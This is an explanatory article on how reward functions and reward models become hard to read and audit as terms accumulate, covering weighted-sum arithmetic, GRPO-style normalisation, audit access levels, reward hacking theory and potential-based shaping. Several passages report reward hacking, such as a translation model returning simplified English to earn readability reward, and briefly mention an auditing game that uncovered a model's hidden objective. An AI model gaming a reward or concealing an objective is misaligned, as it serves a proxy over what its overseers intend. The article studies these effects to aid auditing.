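# Legibility and auditability of reward functions and reward models as they accumulate terms

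## What reward functions and reward models are, and what it means to audit one

A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to what a learning system does. Reinforcement learning trains the system to maximize this score by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes slightly more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and to shape how chatbots answer. When nobody can write the rule down, they train a neural network, usually on human judgements, to produce the score. This network is called a reward model.

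Reward functions and reward models both tend to grow. When a trained system misbehaves, its designer will often add a term to the reward to discourage the fault, then another term for the next fault. Auditing a reward means trying to find out what the total favours, which becomes hard to say after enough of these additions.

### Reward, policy and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the parts of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and can turn a heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the thermostat's rule for choosing an action, such as "heater on below 70". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Training shifts the policy towards choices that earn more reward.

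What training maximises is the return, the total reward over a whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. An action that reduces reward now can still be the best one if it leads to enough reward later, which matters for anyone reading a reward function.

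The thermostat has a single aim. Most tasks have several, and designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Here each r is a reward term, one ingredient such as forward speed, and each w is the weight that multiplies it. In the robot-training program mjlab, a designer registers every term by name with its weight, and the program adds up the weighted terms at each step (*Rewards*, mjlab documentation). A negative weight makes the term a penalty. The form looks transparent, but Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) write in *Constraints as Rewards* that no systematic procedure exists for tuning the terms and weights. They suspect that successful robots take a good deal of trial and error that published papers don't report.

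### How a fault becomes a term

Suppose a designer wants a small two-legged robot to walk forward, save energy and not fall. At each step the robot earns 1 point for not having fallen and up to 1 point for forward speed, and loses 0.002 points for every watt its motors draw. An ordinary walk at full speed draws 100 watts, so it earns 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.80 points per step.

Training finds a higher-scoring gait in which the robot bends its knees backwards, moves just as fast on 60 watts, and earns 1.88. The designer doesn't want this, so she adds a fourth term that subtracts 0.1 points if the knees bend the wrong way throughout. The highest-scoring gait is now a hop that keeps both feet in the air half the time. She adds a fifth term that subtracts 0.5 points multiplied by the share of time both feet are in the air, and the ordinary walk then scores highest.

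| Gait | Power | Three terms | Knee penalty added | Flight penalty added | Energy weight then doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 100 W | 1.80 | 1.80 | **1.80** | 1.60 |
| Knees backwards | 60 W | **1.88** | 1.78 | 1.78 | **1.66** |
| Hopping | 90 W | 1.82 | **1.82** | 1.57 | 1.39 |

Legibility starts to suffer in the last column. Some months later, a colleague doubles the energy weight to spare the battery, and the backward knees return. The knee penalty's weight is still 0.1, but the penalty has lost its influence, meaning how much it changes which behaviour training favours.

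The gaits and power figures are invented, but the two penalties come from Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025), *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*. They started with a standard one-legged simulation that had reward terms for staying up, forward speed and torque, and added the knee penalty. For a two-legged version, they added the flight penalty and a bonus for alternating steps. They also describe a conflict between terms, in which straight legs reduce torque but the knee penalty limits how far the robot can exploit that. The text presents the two-legged terms as additions, but the printed total for that robot omits the knee penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty still applied.

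Asai and colleagues give each term's purpose without saying whether they had first seen the fault it was meant to prevent. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, record some of the history behind the 19 terms they used for a four-legged robot. In earlier attempts, joints had been driven to their limits for a single time step, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz put a large weight on the penalty for that. Penalties on leg contact stopped the robot from scraping its calves on the ground when it walked backwards. Not every term is added to fix a fault. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded longer steps because the result looked better.

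### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can usually say which of two answers to a question they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

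P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula converts the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that A wins. Training then compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to that choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If she chose B, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, raising B's and lowering A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to fit the choices as well as they can.

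Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts unseen comparisons and by the behaviour that results.

Such a model has no terms to look up. An annotator may have preferred an answer because it was correct, or polite, or long, but the comparison records only which answer won. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its scores fit the comparisons, so the way it scores is spread across those parameters. (Parameters are also called weights, but they are not the weights of reward terms.) *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from a language model with 70 billion parameters and adds a layer that turns its internal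 state at the end of an answer into one number. If the annotators liked long answers, the model may well reward length, but no line of code shows whether it does or how much.

Standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, subtracts a hand-written penalty from the reward model's score when the language model drifts too far from its starting point, with a weight that the developer chooses. The reward is therefore already a sum of two terms, a readable penalty and the output of a neural network. A hand-written reward function can also have learned parts. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) keep a short list of named terms and fit only the weights to people's preferences.

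### Why ranking formulas belong here

A recommender system that orders posts in a feed commonly predicts, for each post, how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest. X's ranking formula works this way. Such systems often use no reinforcement learning, since they only compute the totals and sort by them.

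For an auditor, the difference is smaller than it sounds. The formula is still a weighted sum that stands for what the operator wants, the system still shows whatever scores highest, and the operator can still respond to a complaint by adding a term. The weights can also mislead in the same way. Suppose a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1. If the predicted chance of a like on a typical post is 5% and that of a reply is 0.1%, likes contribute 0.05 to the total and replies 0.01, so likes contribute five times as much with a tenth of the weight. An auditor needs the predictions as well as the formula to see this.

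### Reading, predicting and checking

When people ask whether a reward is transparent, they tend to conflate three questions: whether a person can read the specification, whether anyone can predict what training on it will produce, and whether an outsider can check either of these. Legibility, which is how well a reader can tell what behaviour a reward favours, depends on the answers to the first two questions, and auditability depends on the answer to the third.

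To read a hand-written reward correctly, an auditor needs the code that ran, because the documented formula may differ from it. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the documentation of a standard simulated walking task, lists four terms: 5 points per step for staying up, 1.25 times forward speed, and small penalties for large actions and for contact forces. A bug in version 4 kept the contact penalty at zero. Until version 5, the software also gave the staying-up reward when the robot was no longer up. By default a run ends when the robot falls, which limits the effect of this second error, but someone who had read only the formula would have been wrong about two of the four terms.

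Predicting the behavior a reward function will produce is harder than reading the function, and a correct reading does not guarantee a correct prediction. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports experiments on simulated arm movements in which the weight on distance varied across three orders of magnitude. Hardly anything changed when the reward had no effort term. When it included one, the balance between the terms mattered, and too large an effort weight could make the task fail.

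Learned rewards show the same gap. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to reproduce the reward of a simple grid game, which pays 1 when the player reaches a goal block. When they fed it hand-made pictures, the network gave a value near 1 whenever no goal block was visible, even if they had simply deleted the block. This rule is wrong, but policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward would fail badly in a game with an object that makes goal blocks vanish. The tools showed when the network's output changed, but not whether the change would matter to a policy.

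Michaud and colleagues still see a reason to examine rewards as well as the policies they produce, because an aim is often simpler than the means of reaching it and one can inspect it before training anything. The argument seems right for a reward like "reach the goal block", but it weakens with every added term.

What outside auditors can learn depends mostly on their access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from grey-box access to some internals and white-box access to all of them. They add "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and data. Definitions of white-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that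 white-box access typically leaves it out, so it is safer to list the specific items an auditor can access.

| Access to | For reading the specification | For predicting what training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Terms and weights in force; for a reward model, only how its score enters the total | A rerun, given the simulator or prompts and enough computing power |
| Reward model's parameters | Material for interpretability tools, though not for plain reading | Scores for any output, so that an auditor can search for what scores high |
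| Training data | The comparisons people made, and ideally their instructions | Areas where the model had little to learn from |
| Training logs | Which version ran, and when a weight changed | What each term paid as behaviour changed |

mjlab logs how much each term added to the reward over a run, but a term can add a lot without having much influence. For example, a bonus for staying up adds a large amount in every run but doesn't help distinguish between two policies that both stay up.

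Somebody who can query a chatbot has black-box access to the policy but no access to the reward model behind it, a distinction that the usual categories hide. Further access requires the developer's cooperation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to internals, source code and training data at leading AI companies as "currently highly limited". How much access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. More queries and computing power helped most in measuring unfairness between groups, whereas access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who swapped in false responses. None of the three audits concerned a reward function. Goyal and colleagues also cite a closer case, an auditing game in which a team with a model's parameters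 and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not.

Each kind of evidence on this topic has limits. A proof holds for every reward that meets its assumptions, but doesn't establish how many real rewards do. Reviews of rewards cover only the details that designers chose to publish. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single term, though mostly in small settings. Observing deployed systems provides evidence at full scale, but with many causes mixed together. A developer's case report can establish that a failure happened, but not how common it is. Documents and laws record what someone has stated or must disclose, which may not match practice.

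## Theory: why a list of weights does not show what is rewarded

In the walking-robot example, the knee penalty kept its weight of 0.1 but stopped affecting which gait scored highest after a colleague changed a different weight. Simple statistics explain why a term's influence can differ from its weight. Most recent research on this problem comes from language model training, where developers often add several rewards together, but the same arithmetic applies to robots.

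### Scale, spread and overlap

A reward term can change which output training favours only if the outputs differ on it. Suppose a chatbot's reward adds an accuracy score with weight 1 to a friendliness score with weight 0.2. Someone reading the weights would conclude that accuracy counts five times as much. But suppose the accuracy scores of the chatbot's answers lie close together, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.05, while the friendliness scores have a standard deviation of 1. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.2. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the variance of the total, which is its standard deviation squared, is the sum of the two variances:

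0.05² + 0.2² = 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425

Friendliness supplies 0.04 of this, or about 94%, so it mostly determines which answer wins. Changing units can also make one term dominate. If a robot's designer measures speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, the speed term's spread grows a hundredfold while its weight stays the same.

Most terms also overlap. The general formula for the variance of the total is

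Var(R) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i after weighting, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between terms i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the chatbot's designer adds a politeness score that turns out to rise and fall exactly with friendliness, and that all three weighted terms now have a standard deviation of 1. Friendliness and politeness together have a variance of 4, because they always move together, and accuracy has a variance of 1. Manner now supplies 80% of the variance, although it accounts for only two of three equal terms.

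Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely a single term tracks the total:

correlation of term i with the total = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢ σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with all the other terms (a covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two terms' standard deviations). In the first chatbot example, the formula gives 0.24 for accuracy and 0.97 for friendliness.

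A term with a positive weight can still be negatively correlated with the total reward. Suppose a brevity term has a standard deviation of 0.5, a detail term has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.8. Their covariance is −0.4, which outweighs the brevity term's variance of 0.25, so the correlation between brevity and the total is about −0.45. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher despite the reward for brevity. The brevity term still has some influence, because without it the correlation between brevity and the total would be −0.8. To measure a term's influence, an auditor has to compare the total with and without that term.

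The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of terms. Three terms form 3 pairs, while the 19-term reward that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for their four-legged robot has 171. A list of weights doesn't include the correlation between the terms in any of these pairs.

Sometimes the overlap is visible in the code. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used a seven-term reward to train language models to write programs. Four of the terms give 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test, and a program can pass each check only if it passes the one before. The other three terms cover format, similarity to a reference solution and speed. An otherwise perfect program with a syntax error therefore loses at least 0.95 points, even though the weight on syntax is only 0.05.

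### How influence shifts during training

Spread and correlation depend on the outputs the policy currently produces, so they change as it learns. For a term that scores each output 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs that score 1. This is 0.5 when half do, 0.10 when 99% do, and 0 when all do. So a formatting check can have a large influence early in a run and none later, without anyone editing the reward.

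A large reward term can have little influence. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that a format reward may saturate early, dominate the total and dilute more informative rewards such as accuracy. Once saturated, a format reward may well make up most of the total, but it no longer affects which output scores highest, just as a bonus for staying upright stops mattering once a robot no longer falls. The format reward has the most influence while its score is still rising.

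Some newer methods also change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them by training stage, and *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards whose scores vary more among outputs for the same prompt. A run that uses either method has no fixed list of weights, so an auditor would need the training log to know which weights applied at each point.

### GRPO, and why the order of operations matters

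Much of this work concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs and the training program scores them. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

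Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Whether an output counts as good or bad therefore depends only on how it compares with the others for the same prompt.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first and compute the advantage from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two outputs in the group. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same pair. Training therefore pushes no harder towards an output that beats the other on both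 criteria than towards one that beats it on only one.

They fix this by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71. They then rescale the sums across the whole batch of prompts to keep the numbers stable. Ichihara and colleagues had published a very similar fix in September 2025, and *SAW* describes the two as independent.

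Normalising the terms before weighting them also makes the weights easier to read. If the chatbot's designer normalises accuracy and friendliness, then applies weights of 1 and 0.2, accuracy supplies 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variance, which is closer to what a reader would expect. Normalising doesn't remove overlap, so friendliness and politeness would still count the same thing twice. It can also inflate trivial differences. In a group of two responses, readability scores of 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

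*DVAO* treats a large variance as a sign of a stronger learning signal, whereas Ichihara and colleagues treat it as a hazard. One of their experiments supports their view, at least for noisy rewards. A program had to choose among 50 options. Three rewards broadly agreed on which options were best, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although they carried the clearer information.

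The experiments with language models mostly favour normalising first, by varying margins. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call external software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy with 76.3% of outputs correctly formatted, and GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% correctly formatted. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never produced the correct format.

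They then trained another small model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Before this training, the model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a US school competition, and 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. It solved 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were smaller, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two of the five benchmarks.

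Ichihara and colleagues found a more severe failure in translation from English to Japanese. They rewarded both accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. Training with GRPO raised one model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and that sentence scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalised first.

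A method can improve results without making the weights more readable. Hu and colleagues also start from the problem that a reward with a wide spread can dominate the variance of the total. In their worked example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of that variance. Their fix changes only the number GRPO divides by. This affects how hard training pushes on each prompt, but the raw total still determines how outputs rank, so the same reward still dominates within each group. Even so, the largest model in their programming experiments solved 24.1% of a set of test problems after training with the fix, compared with 15.8% after GRPO.

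### Easy rewards and thresholds

Normalising rewards cannot help much when one is far easier to earn than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps under both methods, and its correctness score dropped at first.

Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1 and reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often optimizes for the easier reward regardless of the assigned weights, which slightly overstates their results, since the smallest weight did have an effect. The larger weights probably made little difference because the model can give a short answer to every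 problem, including those it can't solve, so it can still gain reward from brevity when the length weight is reduced.

What worked better was to pay the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold t:

r_easy counts in full if r_hard ≥ t, and counts as 0 otherwise

In the mathematics task, a short answer therefore earns the length reward only if it is also correct. The totals show the difference when both weights are 1.

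| Answer | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns the same reward as a long correct one, which is surely unintended. With the condition in place, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its answers. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

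This reward is arguably more legible than the plain sum, because the order of priorities is explicit. But the weight on length now has no effect when the answer is wrong, so an auditor has to read the weights together with the conditions. That is easy with two terms, but it may be harder than reading a plain sum when there are 20 terms and a dozen conditions.

A threshold also doesn't guarantee that training encourages every correct answer. Suppose a group contains two answers that are correct and short, one that is correct and long, and one that is wrong and long. Their total rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.25, so the long correct answer has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In its method, correctness alone determines whether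 an advantage is positive or negative, and the other rewards affect only its size.

### When rewards pull in different directions

A later paper, *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), deals with open conflicts between rewards. It computes a separate gradient for each reward, meaning the change to the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. If two gradients are compatible, the method reduces the dominance of the larger one. If they conflict, it removes the opposing part from both, or only from the less important one when the developer has named a priority. It averaged 66.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, against 60.7% for GRPO and 59.3% for GDPO, but its answers were longer, at about 2,550 tokens compared with 1,570 and 1,390.

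Whether an output's rewards count as conflicting can depend on the other outputs in its group. One earlier method discards any output that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, kept a set of outputs fixed and enlarged the comparison group from 4 outputs to 64. The decision to keep or discard changed for 16% of the outputs with two rewards and 27% with three. They recover some of the lost information from pairs in which one output is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one, a comparison that needs no weights. The result is a reason for auditors to read training logs cautiously, because a recorded conflict may reflect the group as much as the output.

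### Earlier work on composite reward models

Before GRPO became common, researchers had met related problems when adding up learned reward models. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so pushing its score too high makes outputs worse. This is called over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in rewards that combine several such scores.

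They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the replies with an average of other measures of text quality and diversity instead of human ratings. When they trained on one reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the turning point the proxy point. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from the separate proxy points, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards.

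Different components stop being useful at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts, so a list of weights that is sensible for one run can be harmful for a longer one.

Their remedy was to set a target for each reward at its proxy point and have the training program adjust the weights to reach that target without overshooting it. The two best versions beat training with fixed weights, and one of them was also more stable than the fixed-weight method when they trained both for three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. A list of targets may be easier to understand than a list of weights, but someone has to find the targets, which requires at least occasional access to the true measure of quality. The test also used only two rewards and one small model.

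*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues had also noted that their algorithm guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap.

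Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the scores before adding them. Their concern was that in a plain sum, a very high score for one quality can make up for a poor score in another. They choose a reference answer for each prompt, subtract its score, and transform the difference:

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

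Under the Bradley-Terry model, u is the logarithm of the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. This holds only if people's judgements of the different qualities are independent given the prompt and answer.

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores are 2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6, so they tie at 4.4. After the transformation, the comparison is between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so the balanced answer wins.

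Wang and colleagues trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless and compared their method, which sums transformed scores, with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. Their method improved both qualities together more often, though the judge was another reward model, not a person. In separate runs on a single reward, models trained with their method also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to consult a professional.

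The combined reward has no weights to tune, but the choice of reference plays much the same role. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that score level off sooner, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. An auditor who saw an unweighted sum of two terms and didn't know the reference values could easily misjudge the balance between them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this kind of reshaping as one of several remedies, alongside tighter limits on how far the model may drift and stopping training early.

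### Leaving terms out

Even a designer who knew the exact influence of every term would have to decide which terms to include. No reward covers everything people care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines the seemingly reasonable hope that a reward can safely omit the minor things.

A true reward captures everything the designer wants, while a proxy is the reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

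Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Omitting rooms is safe here only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single room still rewarded. Ignoring differences in value can also make the pair hackable. Giving 1 point for each room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen.

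These examples assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also act at random, the two-room proxy is no longer safe from hacking. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 points a day on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. One that cleans only the attic, on a random 60% of days, averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

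Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and policies that depend only on the current state. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same value. No useful proxy can therefore be both simpler than the true reward and unhackable on such a set.

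The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits them (with later visits discounted), so it is a linear function of these visit counts. If two linear functions increase in even slightly different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other, and a small enough step stays inside an open set. The exception is when both increase in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent. Potential-based shaping can change the numbers in a reward without changing how it ranks policies, so equivalent rewards can look different.

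The theorem still holds when we consider only the policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable return, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't apply to finite sets, such as the robot's eight possible cleaning plans. For any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

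This undermines the argument that a reward with many terms cannot mislead because it leaves out only small things. Extra terms might still make misranked pairs of policies rarer or less harmful, even though a single such pair makes a proxy hackable, however little the two policies differ in true value and however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also propose softer standards, such as counting how many policies a proxy misranks, or ignoring pairs whose true values are nearly equal. Counting would require assumptions about which policies training is likely to encounter.

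## Theory: testing whether two reward functions are equivalent

When a team adds a term to a robot's reward to speed up learning, or deletes one that seems to do nothing, it may change the robot's goal. Comparing the old and new reward values doesn't show whether it has. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values but not the ranking of policies, whereas a single misplaced bonus can reward the robot for moving in circles.

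Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A proof from 1999 identifies one kind of term that can be added to any reward function without changing this order. For other terms, researchers have developed distance measures that are meant to be small when two reward functions favour the same behaviour.

### Potential-based shaping

A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never find it, so designers often add a bonus for progress. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report of such a bonus going wrong. Two researchers rewarded a system for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

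Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that doesn't have this flaw. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The return trip is discounted once because it comes one step later, so the loop adds 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, and a robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

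More generally, each state's potential is added once and subtracted one step later. Over an endless run, all the potentials cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. A robot that starts in B therefore loses 10 in total whatever it does, so the loss doesn't change how policies rank against each other.

Suppose the original reward gives 1 whenever the robot ends a step in B. The table shows this reward, the same reward with the potential-based term added, and a flawed version that adds the 9 points for reaching B but never subtracts anything.

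| | Original | Potential-based | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving from A to B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward for moving from B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Reward for staying in B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Return from A: stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from A: go to B and stay | **10** | **10** | 19 |
| Return from A: go back and forth | 5.3 | 5.3 | **52.6** |

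The potential-based column ranks policies exactly as the original does, although someone reading it would probably conclude that the robot has no reason to prefer staying in B to staying in A, since both give a reward of 0. The one-sided bonus looks closer to the original, with three of four entries unchanged, but it produces the circling seen in the bicycle example.

Klassen's short proof shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. This holds for any policy the robot follows afterwards, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proves a converse, that any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A term without the potential form may still be harmless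 for a particular robot, but showing that requires knowing the robot's surroundings.

Most of the penalties that designers add to fix faults don't have this form. The knee penalty in the walking-robot example subtracts points for every step with backward knees and never adds them back. This is appropriate because the designer wanted to change which gait scored highest. Equivalence is the right test for a term that is only supposed to help learning, or for a rewrite that is supposed to change nothing.

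Small differences in how a designer writes a term can decide whether it passes the equivalence test. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a robot locomotion task, contrasts direct shaping, which adds the current value of Φ to the reward at every step, with potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. Whether runs end also matters. A constant bonus per step does not change the optimal policy if runs never end. But if a fall ends the run, the proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero, and a constant bonus then rewards not falling.

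Even a term that passes the equivalence test can affect what a robot learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates instead. A good potential shortens training and a bad one may lengthen it, so if the team stops training early, two equivalent rewards can produce different policies.

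### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping

Few teams can write down the potential that separates two versions of a reward, and a learned reward has no formula to inspect. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a distance between rewards that automatically cancels any shaping. The paper puts two rewards in the same equivalence class if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus potential-based shaping.

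Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two steps. It starts by converting each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

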